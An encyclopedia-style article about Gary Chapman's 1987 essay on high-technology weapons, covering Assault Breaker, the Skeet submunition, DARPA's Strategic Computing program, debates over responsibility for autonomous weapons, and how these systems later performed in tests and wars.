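# Gary Chapman's "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons" (1987)

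## The essay and the weapons it was about

"The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons" is an essay by Gary Chapman, an American writer on technology and public policy, about the computerized weapons that the United States was building or planning in the 1980s. It is the third of eleven chapters in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), which Chapman edited with David Bellin. Chapman was then executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an association of computer scientists that had become an outspoken critic of the military's use of computer science.

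Jacky (1989), a contributor to the book, listed its full contents in *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, a post to an online discussion group. Chapman's chapter follows an overview and a history of computers in weapons. The chapters after it cover computer failure and nuclear war, the Strategic Defense Initiative (President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a missile shield), military artificial intelligence, and how far anyone can trust weapons software. The last chapters cover the economy, university research and moral philosophy. Judging by this division of topics, Chapman's chapter dealt mainly with the non-nuclear battlefield.

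Chapman was a medic in the Army Special Forces during the Vietnam War, according to his obituary in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He got to know many high-technology weapon systems there, according to the CPSR newsletter's notice welcoming him as director, reprinted in Latella's *Remembering Gary* (2011). He earned a degree in political science from Occidental College in 1979, then did doctoral work at Stanford, where he studied political philosophy, artificial intelligence and the military's uses of AI. In 1984 he heard that CPSR was looking for its first director. Severo Ornstein, its co-founder, told him the job had gone to someone else. Chapman insisted on an interview, and after the board heard him speak, he got the job. He started on January 1, 1985, and stayed until 1991.

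CPSR was only a few years old. Duffy, in *My remembrance of Gary Chapman*, traces it to 1981, when Ornstein and other computer professionals began to meet informally at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. The Reagan administration was talking about the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and doctors had already organized to explain what such a war would do to people. The computer scientists asked whether a program error could start a war by accident, and whether artificial intelligence in the command system would weaken human control of the weapons. They incorporated in 1983, the year the Defense Department began a large research program in military artificial intelligence. From 1985 onward, Chapman wrote about that program and the Army's new way of fighting in CPSR Newsletter articles separate from the essay.

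### The case for computers in battle

The planners started from the fact that NATO was outnumbered. Across the border in Germany, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had roughly three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armored personnel carriers, according to Watts (2007) in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*. The Pact would also choose when to attack, and its supply lines were shorter. NATO had little ground to give up. If its armies could not stop an attack, its remaining threat was to use nuclear weapons first, and by the 1980s even people inside the Pentagon thought that threat was weakening.

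George Donohue and Theodore Gold made the fullest version of the argument in the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Extended-Range Smart Conventional Weapon Systems* (1988), a paper they wrote for a government panel on long-range weapons. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would be less willing to start a war they did not expect to win quickly, so better conventional weapons could make war less likely and reduce NATO's dependence on nuclear ones. This is the planners' strongest case, and it matters here because it treats smart weapons as an alternative to the nuclear weapons that had first alarmed CPSR's founders.

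Part of their argument was geometric. A weapon with a range of 20 kilometers, placed a third of that distance behind the front line, covers almost 40 kilometers of front and about 360 square kilometers of enemy ground. With a range of 200 kilometers and the same proportional setback, it covers more than 370 kilometers of front, as much as three or four army corps would hold together, and over 36,000 square kilometers of enemy ground. An attacker wins by massing his forces at one point before the defender can do the same. With long-range missiles, the defender could keep his launchers scattered, where they were harder to destroy, and still fire most of them at the point of attack.

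The Army had meanwhile changed its doctrine, issuing a new edition of Field Manual 100-5 in August 1982 that set out what it called AirLand Battle. MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, described it as the Army's basic "how to fight" principles for Europe, Korea and the Middle East. Van Velzen (1986), in *What's AirLand Battle?*, a critical summary for a peace magazine, highlighted its emphasis on offense, mobility and "deep strikes" far behind the enemy's front line. Officers had to use their own initiative as events unfolded, instead of carrying out a fixed plan as they would have under an older style of command. To do that well they needed to know where the enemy was, which led to the interest in sensors and computers. Latella, drawing on Chapman's newsletter study of the doctrine, explains that its basic assumption was that information is the most valuable tool for a side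 that cannot count on superior numbers.

Senior Air Force officers talked in the same way. At a symposium described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Vast Potential of Tactical Technology* (1987), General Lawrence Skantze, who ran the service's weapons development, asked for "the technical advantage needed to fight outnumbered and win." Lieutenant General Melvin Chubb promised "real-time battle management." A new radar aircraft would track vehicles on the ground and pass their positions straight to pilots, who would no longer attack "targets that were targets twenty-four hours ago." Chubb also looked forward to a more distant technology, a "neuro computer" the size of a coffee can with the power of five to ten Cray supercomputers.

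Another motive for the weapons was to save soldiers' lives. Stanford University's *Arguments For*, a web page on the reasons people have given for autonomous weapons, lists this motive first and traces it to the political damage done by American deaths in unpopular wars. It cites General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, by way of one of Chapman's newsletter articles. Westmoreland was confident that Americans would welcome developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine." The argument also had a practical side in Europe, where manned aircraft were the only non-nuclear means of reaching Soviet tank columns far behind the front and would have had to fly through the Warsaw Pact's air defenses.

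Donohue and Gold favored smart weapons but wrote that they "are not a high-technology panacea," and that tactics, training, leadership and morale were critically important. They used "smart" for any weapon that receives information in flight to help it select a target, get past countermeasures or position its payload, though they suggested that "not dumb" might describe most of these weapons better.

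Their paper also poses a problem for the planners. If both sides had the new weapons and the weapons worked only against fixed targets, the Warsaw Pact would gain more, because NATO depended more heavily on airfields and ports. The benefit to the defender depended on hitting moving targets. Yet Donohue and Gold expected the main gains of the next ten to twenty years to come from attacking fixed sites, railways, transmitters such as radars, and vehicles closer to the front, rather than moving targets deep in the enemy's rear. The best-known smart weapon project of the period was designed to hit those deep, moving targets.

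### Assault Breaker, step by step

That project was Assault Breaker, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, began in 1978. Soviet doctrine called for armies to attack in waves, and Assault Breaker was meant to destroy the second wave on the road, before it could move through any gap the first had made. Defense officials believed it could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to do this. The GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, gave a preliminary cost of about $5.3 billion for a minimum force, enough to cover the fronts of two American corps.

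The GAO also laid out the sequence of operations for the version that the Army would fire from the ground:

1. An aircraft flies in circles behind NATO's own lines while its radar, Pave Mover, surveys a chosen area for moving vehicles.
2. The radar sends its data to a control station on the ground, where computers and analysts look for likely targets.
3. The battlefield commander studies the result and decides whether to attack.
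4. The crew launches a missile toward the column. The radar follows both missile and column and sends the missile corrected positions as the vehicles move.
5. Above the column, the missile releases its submunitions, the small weapons that it carries in place of a single warhead.
6. Each submunition looks for a vehicle and attacks it.

In the GAO's account, the human decision comes at the third step, and no other follows it. The commander decides to attack a group of moving objects on a radar display. The development radar could not distinguish tanks from less valuable vehicles such as trucks, and defense officials thought the finished system might need to do so to be worth its cost. The choice of individual vehicles happens entirely in the last step, miles from anyone on the launching side.

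DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. One was a small winged missile that steered itself into the target. The other, Skeet, was about the shape of a hockey puck, could not steer, and traveled in groups of four on a carrier. In the version that the Air Force later fielded, the carrier hangs from a parachute, spins its Skeets up to speed and throws them out about 100 feet above the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons*. As a Skeet flies, its infrared sensor sweeps the ground for something hot, especially an engine compartment. When the sensor detects a target in its line of fire, the explosive goes off and forms a metal plate into a high-speed slug, which strikes the vehicle from above.

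The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, explained the reasons for this design in *Technology Issues* (1987), a chapter of its study of NATO's plans to attack follow-on forces. Tanks carry their thickest armor in front, so the roof is a better target. Ordinary cluster bombs also hit roofs, but their bomblets fall at random, typically one to every 20 square meters. The area of a tank's top that a bomblet can penetrate may be as small as one square meter, which gives each tank under the pattern about one chance in twenty of being hit there. Dropping more bomblets mostly means hitting more of the empty ground between the tanks. A sensor reduces that waste but makes each submunition more expensive. The agency's representative prices were $100 for an unguided bomblet, $5,000 for a Skeet and $50,000 for a submunition that guides itself to impact.

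A second reason to take people out of the last step was the number and spread of the targets. A laser-guided bomb of the Vietnam era needed someone close enough to see the target and keep a beam on it. Watts points out that this works badly when targets are numerous or spread over a wide area, and a Soviet tank division on the march was both. Operators could not have picked out each vehicle in turn, so the job that planners had set for Assault Breaker required autonomy (the selection and attack of a target without further human action).

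Skeet's autonomy was limited. Each one searched only a small patch of ground, so it could use a simple, fairly cheap sensor. The self-guiding submunitions would begin their search from a kilometer up and cover more ground. By 1987 the Air Force was also working on an Autonomous Guided Bomb. Major General Richard Steere told the symposium that its infrared seeker could recognize targets and steer the bomb to them. The pilot could release it and leave, with no need for a data link or for another aircraft to mark the target. The wider the area a weapon searches, the more it depends on automatic target recognition, the software that identifies targets in sensor data. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that even in the simplest designs, a sensor working "without human intervention" might be fooled, possibly by just the fresh foliage and nets that Soviet crews were known to put over their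 vehicles.

### The Strategic Computing program

Skeet's electronics had one narrow task, but DARPA's Strategic Computing program aimed to produce machines that could do work requiring judgment. The program began in 1983 with a plan to spend $600 million over five years. *Computing, research, and war*, an article by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, describes how the program changed artificial intelligence research. The military had paid for most American research in the field since around 1960 but had not tied the money to particular products. Now DARPA picked three applications, with links to all three armed services, that were hard enough to "pull" the underlying technology forward.

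One was an autonomous land vehicle, which would find its own way across country. Latella, who followed the program through CPSR, describes the eventual aim as vehicles with combat missions. The pilot's associate would be an electronic assistant in a fighter's cockpit that took over some of the pilot's tasks. It might even fly the aircraft while the pilot was fainting under hard acceleration. Skantze cited that danger and "information overload" in 1987, when he said the Air Force wanted to "offload whatever functions we can from the pilot to expert systems." The battle management system would gather reports on a battle, assess the situation and help commanders decide what to do. One version dealt with combat at sea and in the air, and DARPA and the Army had another for AirLand Battle. In the second part of his newsletter article on that doctrine, Chapman called "battle management" an oxymoron.

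These three systems would have changed the human role to different degrees. The battle management system would advise an officer, who could reject the advice if there were time to consider it. The pilot's associate would mostly advise and sometimes act, while the combat vehicle would have no crew on board to advise.

The program had the support of a Defense Science Board task force led by Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate. The Pentagon had asked the task force to list promising military uses of machine intelligence, and it named seven in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984): war simulation, battle management, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, missile defense, the pilot's associate and logistics. The task force judged DARPA "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific problems. It put expert systems at the core of nearly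 everything. These programs apply facts and rules taken from human specialists and can match a specialist's performance within a narrow field.

Lederberg's task force acknowledged that much work remained. A laboratory demonstration might need 100 rules and could take a day to produce its answer, while a "life or death" system would need 10,000 rules and have one second. Someone would first have to understand how human experts did the job and then extract the rules from them. The task force warned that this might cost more than the hardware and everything else combined.

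Its members could not agree on how soon any of this would arrive, and they printed their conflicting forecasts in signed appendices. They also disagreed about whether autonomous land, air or undersea vehicles would be of much use in combat, and said that each type deserved its own full study. Some worried that the promise of the new machines would distort what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. They all agreed that the armed forces had barely begun to use the microcomputers and networks already on sale.

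## Chapman's argument and how it was received

Chapman argued against these weapons in the CPSR Newsletter. Five of his claims are in the second part of "AirLand Battle Doctrine," a study published in the fall 1985 and winter 1986 issues. His political conclusion is in "Thinking About 'Autonomous' Weapons," from fall 1987. Latella reprints long passages from both. A few more lines from Chapman's newsletter writing appear on Stanford University's *Autonomous Weapons*, a website that four students made in 1995–96. These articles cover the same subject as the 1987 essay and date from the same years, but the essay may have made the case differently.

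### What artificial intelligence could handle

Chapman claimed that artificial intelligence would fail in battle. He argued that researchers had built working systems only where the variables were few enough and well enough understood. He thought war was the most chaotic and least understood human activity, so a battle management system would be an attempt to automate something nobody knew how to do. The military, he wrote, was "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war." He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who had said that good work in AI automates "what we know how to do" and not what we would like to know how to do.

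Chapman was reacting to two enthusiastic claims about military computing. B. P. McCune had written in a technical paper that AI systems, unlike people, are "good at handling the myriad details of complex situations," such as military ones. Researchers at General Electric were reportedly working on a battle management system that would deal with "missing or contradictory information." Chapman replied that a computer able to produce useful analyses with missing information "will truly be a marvel."

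The joke was unfair, because doctors and commanders work from incomplete information all the time, and medical diagnosis programs had done so since the 1970s by attaching a degree of confidence to each conclusion. Contradictory reports are harder to handle, especially when an enemy is producing them on purpose. But Chapman's main premise was sound for its time, and the Pentagon's advisers partly agreed with it. Lederberg's task force, which supported the Strategic Computing program, had said that someone must understand how human experts do a job before anyone can write the rules for it. Nobody had fought a war in Europe with these weapons, so there were no experienced commanders to copy.

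Chapman's argument is much stronger against battle management systems than against smart munitions, however, because a munition does not have to deal with the battle as a whole. A Skeet only had to detect a hot engine. In a review of Manuel DeLanda's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, Warner (1993) compared two early robot weapons that had alarmed DeLanda. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that flew into enemy airspace, provoked a radar into transmitting and homed in on the signal. PROWLER was an unmanned tank that could go on attack missions. Warner thought the drone was more likely to work, because identifying a radar signal is much easier than identifying what matters in a video image of a battlefield. He would not have been surprised to see both in service, since engineers find out what is possible and managers settle for that if it is still useful. PROWLER might never master a battlefield,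 but it could perhaps patrol a perimeter.

Latella offered an anecdote in support of Chapman. In the late 1990s, American military agencies looking for research partners showed him and his colleagues in Italy a promotional film about the battlefield of the future, with the same scenarios Chapman had described in the newsletter. About ten years later, Latella saw essentially the same film again. He found this reassuring and hoped that a version of it would appear every year, always as a vision of the future.

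### Sensors, distance and firepower

Chapman also argued that unreliable sensors and programs lead to more bombing, and he took his evidence from the Vietnam War. The US Air Force ran the war's main sensor network, Igloo White, from the late 1960s until early 1973 to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North Vietnam through Laos to the South. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads to pick up engine noise and ground vibrations. Another aircraft circled overhead and relayed the sensors' radio signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Computers and analysts there used the order in which the sensors went off to work out how fast a convoy was moving and where it would be next. Controllers then sent aircraft to bomb that spot, sometimes without the crew seeing a truck.

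The Army's leaders expected such technology to make firepower more precise. Common Dreams (2022), a news and opinion site, quotes General Westmoreland telling an Army lobbying group that computers would help find, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, with "first round kill probabilities approaching certainty." On the trail, however, the sensors could mistake other sounds for trucks, and the computer gave only a predicted position. A crew with unguided bombs and an uncertain target position can do little except bomb a wider area.

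Chapman wrote cautiously that "it has been argued" that the unreliability of the sensors and programs contributed significantly to the weight of American bombing. He said the United States dropped three times as much bomb tonnage on Southeast Asia as all the powers dropped in the Second World War, though common estimates are closer to twice as much. A more serious problem is that most of the bombs fell on South Vietnam, while Igloo White mainly covered the trail in Laos. Bad sensor data may have wasted many bombs on the trail, but it cannot explain most of the total.

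The weapons of the 1980s also used sensors differently. Igloo White's sensors lay beside the road and most of its bombs had none, whereas each Skeet carried its own, so planners could expect to use fewer weapons for each vehicle destroyed. Chapman's argument implies that if Soviet crews could easily fool the sensors, NATO would have to fire more Skeets for the same result. At $5,000 each, it could not do so for long.

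Chapman also gave a separate explanation for heavy firepower that concerned people more than equipment. Studies at the National War College during the Vietnam War suggested that routine bombing from very high altitudes, with only coordinates and electronic information to identify the target, produced a tendency toward "over-killing." Chapman reported their conclusion that people who kill from far away and hardly ever meet their victims are much more willing to order heavy firepower.

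The bomber crews were far from the people below and also knew very little about them. Ignorance alone could account for the overkill, since a crew with only coordinates cannot tell when it has done enough. The distinction matters because a better picture of the target would reduce the ignorance but not the distance. Closeness does not always bring restraint either, since soldiers under fire will ask for all the artillery they can get. Latella thought readers should keep Chapman's remarks in mind when thinking about drones. Drones offer a way to tell whether distance or ignorance is the cause, because an operator may be thousands of miles away and still be watching the target on video.

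### Soldiers as bystanders or casualties

Chapman expected fast, highly automated and very destructive systems to turn most soldiers into "either bystanders or casualties." He also expected them to make war more confusing. He wrote that officers learn at West Point that "no battle plan survives contact with the enemy" and apparently forget it when they leave. Military magazines' descriptions of AirLand Battle reminded him of advertisements for business computers, which promised small companies the advantages of large ones without the expense. In another newsletter passage Stanford University quotes, he warned that the policy of relying on advanced weapons left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems."

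The West Point maxim supports Chapman's argument less than he thought. It is a warning against trusting a fixed plan, and AirLand Battle doctrine included the same warning. An officer whose plan has just collapsed urgently needs to know where the enemy is. Chapman had to show that the computers would create more confusion for such an officer than they resolved.

Some evidence for this came from NATO itself. *My life as a NATO collaborator* (Borenstein, 1989), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a 1987 workshop on the alliance's command computers. A retired British air commodore told Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, that to find out how many planes were on the ground at a base, he would have to type something like "DD c=b 27 a16" into the current systems. Borenstein added that such systems usually held more data than a person could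 digest in a lifetime, though a commander might have only minutes or seconds to use it. Most senior officers were deeply skeptical of the systems and reluctant to rely on them at crucial moments. Chapman was right about the confusion, at least for the systems then in use, but these officers had not become bystanders, because they kept control by distrusting the computer.

The planners might also have replied that soldiers who become bystanders at least stay alive. Chapman knew that the Army had a practical reason to want fewer soldiers in the fighting. The number of American males aged 15 to 19 had fallen by a fifth, from about 10.7 million in 1980 to 8.6 million, according to his newsletter writing, which the Stanford students cite. His objection holds only if the machines fail to protect the people they replace, so it again depends on how reliable the machines are.

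### Who answers for a death

Chapman's moral argument did not depend on whether the weapons worked. He called the prospect that a machine's decision might send people to kill or to die "a concentrated form of modern barbarism." He reasoned that a machine able to kill is capable of murder, but nobody can punish it because it cannot feel remorse, suffering, guilt or a sense of responsibility. He knew of no demon in history that could commit murder but could not suffer punishment. He thought building such a machine would probably be as irreversible as developing nuclear weapons.

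The word "murder" is a problem here because murder requires intent, and Chapman himself said that the machines would have no motive. That makes an autonomous weapon more like a land mine than a demon. Neither the weapon nor the mine can be punished, but people can blame whoever laid the mine.

*Computing, research, and war* (1989), by the Irvine researchers Beusmans and Wieckert, argues that responsibility must stay with the commanding officer who orders the weapon's use and the operator who decides to use it, according to a summary on Stanford University's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, a page of a student site. It holds that the designers share this responsibility because they build into the weapon the knowledge of what a target is and how to find one. Chapman wrote as if no person could be held responsible for the death, but nothing in his premises rules this out, since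 he showed at most that the machine cannot be.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) later supplied a better premise by considering machines that learn. Matthias argued that their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly bear responsibility for it. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility. On this view, what matters is whether people can foresee the machine's behavior, and its lack of guilt is irrelevant. The argument would cover a weapon that learned, but not a Skeet or an expert system whose rules people had written by hand.

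Chapman's other premise, that nobody can punish a machine, is also open to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers future military robots whose actions would be based on internal states like beliefs, desires and values. Cruise missiles and torpedoes do not count as autonomous in this sense, and neither would anything the Pentagon was building in the 1980s.

A weaker form of Chapman's worry is harder to dismiss. The students pointed out that calling a weapon "autonomous" implies that the computer is at fault, which could help people deny responsibility. With Assault Breaker, for example, the commander would approve an attack on a column of moving vehicles, and each Skeet would find its own target. If one hit a bus full of refugees, the commander could say he had not chosen the bus, and the designers could say they had not ordered the attack.

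### The political conclusion

In the fall of 1987, Chapman turned from the weapons to the policy behind them. Robots in factories, he wrote, had made some people wonder whether jobs exist to produce goods or to let people live meaningful lives, and autonomous weapons should likewise make people reflect on why they use force. If modern weapons were making war "too lethal even for humans to fight," he argued, the whole system of providing for national security was irrational. He wanted the country to put its best minds and most of its money into building peace. Stanford University's *Conclusion* cites his newsletter writing for the figure that the Pentagon was spending more than $300 million a year to develop autonomous weapons.

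A system can be irrational for everyone together even when no single government can safely leave it. NATO's leaders could have agreed with Chapman and still had the Warsaw Pact's tanks to worry about, and the planners believed that their weapons would make nuclear war less likely. Warner raised a similar objection to DeLanda. He wrote that experience had shown that the alternative to high-tech war is low-tech war, "war with spears or clubs or fists," and argued that armies should use robots if doing so could spare soldiers. He conceded that a country might fight more recklessly if war caused few casualties on its own side. That is a stronger point against the weapons than Chapman's charge of irrationality, because it applies even to a government that has good reason to arm.

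### Readers of the book

There is no known review of Chapman's chapter. The known reactions are to *Computers in Battle* as a whole or to other chapters in it. Latella, writing in memory of a friend, reports that the National Computer Press Association named the book the best computer book of the year, but no other source confirms the award.

Jacky recommended the book in 1989 to a reader of a military discussion group who had asked what to read on computers in weapon systems. He called it the most comprehensive review available and thought its bibliography the best on the subject. Alan Borning's chapter on nuclear weapons alone had more than 140 references, which Borning and his colleagues had collected over about five years. Jacky also called the book "quite partisan," though "extremely thoroughly researched." He warned that many of the group's readers might find it too political and philosophical,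 and that it did not describe existing weapons in technical depth. Jacky contributed to the book, so his criticisms deserve more weight than his praise. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, his later web page about his own chapter, shows some of this partisanship. It mentions the "blustering responses" of the Strategic Computing program's advocates in the Defense Department and the "evasions" of its apologists among computer scientists.

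It is uncertain whether Chapman's essay influenced later works on the subject. Beusmans and Wieckert wrote about smart weapons, battle management and war games after teaching an undergraduate course on military computing in 1987. They cited CPSR and David Parnas, another contributor to the book, as evidence of growing concern among computer scientists. They evidently knew of Chapman's circle, but may not have used his essay. DeLanda (1991), in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, traced the military use of machines and information from Renaissance artillery through the Nazi blitzkrieg to battle management systems. Chapman's newsletter study also went back to the blitzkrieg, but DeLanda could have drawn that history from many other sources.

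The Stanford students used Chapman's work, though they quoted his newsletter writing rather than the essay. Stanford University's *Bibliography* lists both the book and the fall 1987 issue of the newsletter. They drew on him for the cases both for and against the weapons, including his estimate that Soviet technology was at least five to seven years behind. They called the Gulf War of 1991 an overwhelming success for semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and gave the weapons much of the credit for a short war with few American casualties. But they counted the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the computerized Aegis system, as a failure of an autonomous weapon. Stanford University's *Arguments Against* also raises a problem that is not among Chapman's five claims, which is how such a weapon would recognize that someone was surrendering.

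Borenstein had read at least part of the book, since he cited Tom Athanasiou's chapter for the point that nobody yet knew how to make expert systems reliable or verifiable. He was a pacifist who had traveled 500 miles at 15 to march against the Vietnam War, and he was inclined to refuse when NATO invited him to its workshop. He told the officer in charge of his panel, Lieutenant Commander David Blower, that he thought some of the group's ideas were extremely dangerous. Blower replied that in that case he should come, because NATO wanted to know about any dangers.

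One idea was to let officers practice on the real command computer. Borenstein feared that little more than the word "SIMULATION" at the top of the screen would separate an exercise from a missile launch. According to a box printed with his article, data from a war game got into the North American air defense computers in November 1979 and put American forces on nuclear alert for six minutes. Another idea was to use expert systems to advise the operators. An officer with seconds to decide might press whatever button the computer recommended, and the computer would in effect control the missiles, though nobody had decided that it should.

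The officers at the workshop took these warnings seriously, but some of the civilians did not. One contractor agreed that his AI system was probably more dangerous than a conventional one, "if you were interested in that sort of question." The final report called practice on the real system potentially very dangerous and recommended avoiding it entirely in some contexts. The panel compromised on AI, stating that AI was not "yet" ready for these systems and that research should continue. Borenstein thought most of the AI researchers knew this was dishonest but wanted to keep their military funding.

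Borenstein and Chapman largely agreed about expert systems in war, but they responded differently. Chapman asked the country to turn its talent and money away from such weapons. Borenstein came home believing that pacifists should not leave the military "to the violent of heart," and that he could trust the officers he had met more than the researchers.

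## Whether the weapons proved reliable and became autonomous

Chapman claimed that artificial intelligence would fail in battle and that unreliable sensors would lead to heavier bombing. Whether the weapons worked does not settle either claim, because accuracy, the choice of target and the absence of a human operator are separate matters. A bomb can land exactly where its guidance sent it and destroy a bus, while another can destroy the right tank only because a pilot held a laser on it. Since 1987, engineers have made much more progress on accuracy than on getting a machine to choose the right target.

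### Assault Breaker and Skeet

DARPA began testing the parts of Assault Breaker in 1978 and finished by testing them together at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in late 1982. Several of these combined trials failed. In the last one, five self-guiding submunitions each hit a different tank, but the tanks were parked and a radar on the ground replaced the airborne one. The Skeet submunitions hit nothing in the final trials. DARPA had shown that a missile could carry submunitions to a group of tanks and that the submunitions could then find them, but not that the system could follow and destroy a column on the road, which was its purpose.

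Neither the Army nor the Air Force adopted the whole system, but each took the parts it liked. The full system would have made the Army's missiles depend on the Air Force's radar, and it competed for money with the tanks and fighters that the two services already wanted. DARPA's own account, *Assault Breaker*, counts the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile among the results and describes them as highly successful. Both served in the 1991 Gulf War. Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 sorties and once found 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the town of Khafji. Coalition aircraft then stopped the vehicles. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles, but they scattered ordinary bomblets. In 2003 it canceled the version that would have carried tank-hunting submunitions. The part of the system meant to choose individual vehicles had mostly not reached the troops.

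Skeet was the exception. The Air Force put forty Skeet warheads into a bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991) describes the bomb's troubled development. One exploding warhead often set off its neighbors too early, and in 1989 the Air Force suspended testing and warned the manufacturer that it might end the contract. The redesigned weapon did much better. By May 1991 the Air Force had counted 33 successful developmental tests and two failures, both before the redesign. Eleven of 14 operational tests had also succeeded, and the test manager's early analysis attributed the other three results to the aircraft. In 27 tests with live warheads, the weapon disabled an average of about 60 percent more vehicles per pass than the Air Force required, though it fell short in five of them. The Air Force had also run ten tests with countermeasures meant to confuse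 the sensor, but had analyzed only three. The weapon exceeded the requirement in all three.

These are good results for a sensor that, by Chapman's argument, should have failed. The GAO mainly questioned what counted as a kill. Skeet's slug tends to stop a vehicle without destroying it. A tank with a hole in its radiator is out of the fight at the front, but far behind the front the crew may be able to repair it and rejoin the column without delaying the advance. The Air Force meant to use the weapon mainly in the enemy's rear, but it had no accepted way to measure delay, so it judged the weapon by the standard for the front.

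The weapon also had to suit the way pilots flew. *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 1998 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), found it effective only when released at low altitude. Most American pilots had stopped attacking from low altitude in the first week of the Gulf War because of Iraqi guns and missiles. The Air Force therefore added a tail kit that corrected for wind and allowed release from higher up. On April 2, 2003, B-52 crews dropped six of the improved bombs on a column of Iraqi tanks heading south from Baghdad. Officials said the bombs destroyed the tanks, according to Burnham's Air Force news report, *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*.

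That was more than twenty years after the trials at White Sands. The Pentagon stopped buying cluster munitions in 2007 and has used them in combat only once since 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. Skeet therefore has a respectable test record but has hardly been used in combat, and an official account of one attack is not enough to determine how often Skeet would have picked the wrong vehicle.

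In *Educating Our Bullets*, Arnone (1998), an Army officer, complained that the press had called the guided bombs of the Gulf War "smart" when an operator had selected their targets. He reserved the word for munitions that search for a target and attack it on their own. In 1998 these could distinguish a vehicle from a rock, a bush or a building, but not one kind of vehicle from another. He wanted the next generation to recognize a rocket launcher among tanks. His plan left the ability to avoid civilian vehicles for later, and the ability to distinguish friend from foe for last.

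Arnone also reports that in a 1997 Army exercise, 220 rounds of SADARM, an artillery shell that carried submunitions similar to Skeet, did as much damage to armored vehicles as 3,600 rounds of the older kind. SADARM proved unreliable in later testing: from a sample of 37 submunitions, testers estimated that 51 percent worked, when the Army required 80 percent. Yet even if the shells had been only half as effective as the exercise suggested, 440 of them would have replaced 3,600 older ones. An unreliable sensor makes an army fire more of its smart munitions, as Chapman's argument about firepower implies, but the total can still be far lower than with shells that have no sensor.

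### What became of Strategic Computing

None of the three Strategic Computing applications became the weapon or assistant that DARPA had advertised, although the battle management work produced something the Navy used. Roland's history of the program, *Strategic Computing* (2002), reports that in 1987, the year of Chapman's essay, the autonomous land vehicle had just passed its obstacle avoidance tests after an overhaul. Parts of its vision system had gone into two other vehicles, but people drove those by remote control. DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade. A quarter of a century later, the GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) reported the end of another Army effort, which aimed only at vehicles that could partly drive themselves.

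The Pilot's Associate came closer. In March 1988 its builders demonstrated it in a cockpit simulator, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that the system needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers by about 1990. A second demonstration, in November 1989, also went well, and the Air Force began preparing the system for more realistic conditions. By around 1991 it was clear that the system would never enter service. Because the demonstrations were simulations, they could not show how it would cope with enemy actions its programmers had not imagined.

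The Navy's battle management system fits Chapman's argument least well. One of its expert systems, FRESH, tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped assign them to tasks. By 1987 the Navy used it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what took the fleet's staff about 15 hours. A second system, on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, showed promise during a six-month voyage but could not keep up with events. Its designers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearances, so the Navy removed the secret data before sending the program back to them, and they had to guess what information the system needed.

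Chapman had called "battle management" an oxymoron, but the Navy evidently found some use for it. FRESH matched ships to tasks, which is closer to scheduling than to fighting because the facts are mostly known and no enemy is deliberately changing them. It succeeded on the kind of problem Chapman said AI could handle, with a limited number of well-understood variables. The Army's version was more ambitious. It aimed to cut the time a corps staff needed to write a battle plan from three days to two hours, and by 1987 the Army was enthusiastic about an early prototype. That is some evidence that the work was useful, though a division's approval of a prototype in peacetime does not show that it would work in war.

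Another explanation for the failures is budget cuts. The Reagan administration asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but after a series of cuts the program had about $104 million to spend. Carnegie Mellon received one autonomous vehicle instead of five, and some applications never got the parallel computers planned for them. Roland reports that some insiders blamed the cuts for the program's modest results. More money might have produced a faster Pilot's Associate, but it seems less likely that another $38 million would have given the land vehicle the computer vision it needed for combat.

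### Guided weapons in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War persuaded much of the public that smart weapons worked, but most of the bombs were unguided. The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the air campaign, found that guided munitions made up 8 percent of the munitions used but 84 percent of the cost. The average unguided bomb cost $649, and the average laser-guided bomb more than $30,000. Commanders told some pilots to save guided munitions for tanks, artillery and other valuable targets, and stopped using Tomahawk cruise missiles after February 1, possibly because of the price.

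The GAO also checked claims about accuracy. The Pentagon had reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets, but about a third of those reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. A scheduled F-117 mission also had only a 75 percent chance of releasing its bomb. The GAO put the chance that a planned strike would hit its target at between 41 and 60 percent, depending on whether the doubtful hits were counted. It still called this highly effective.

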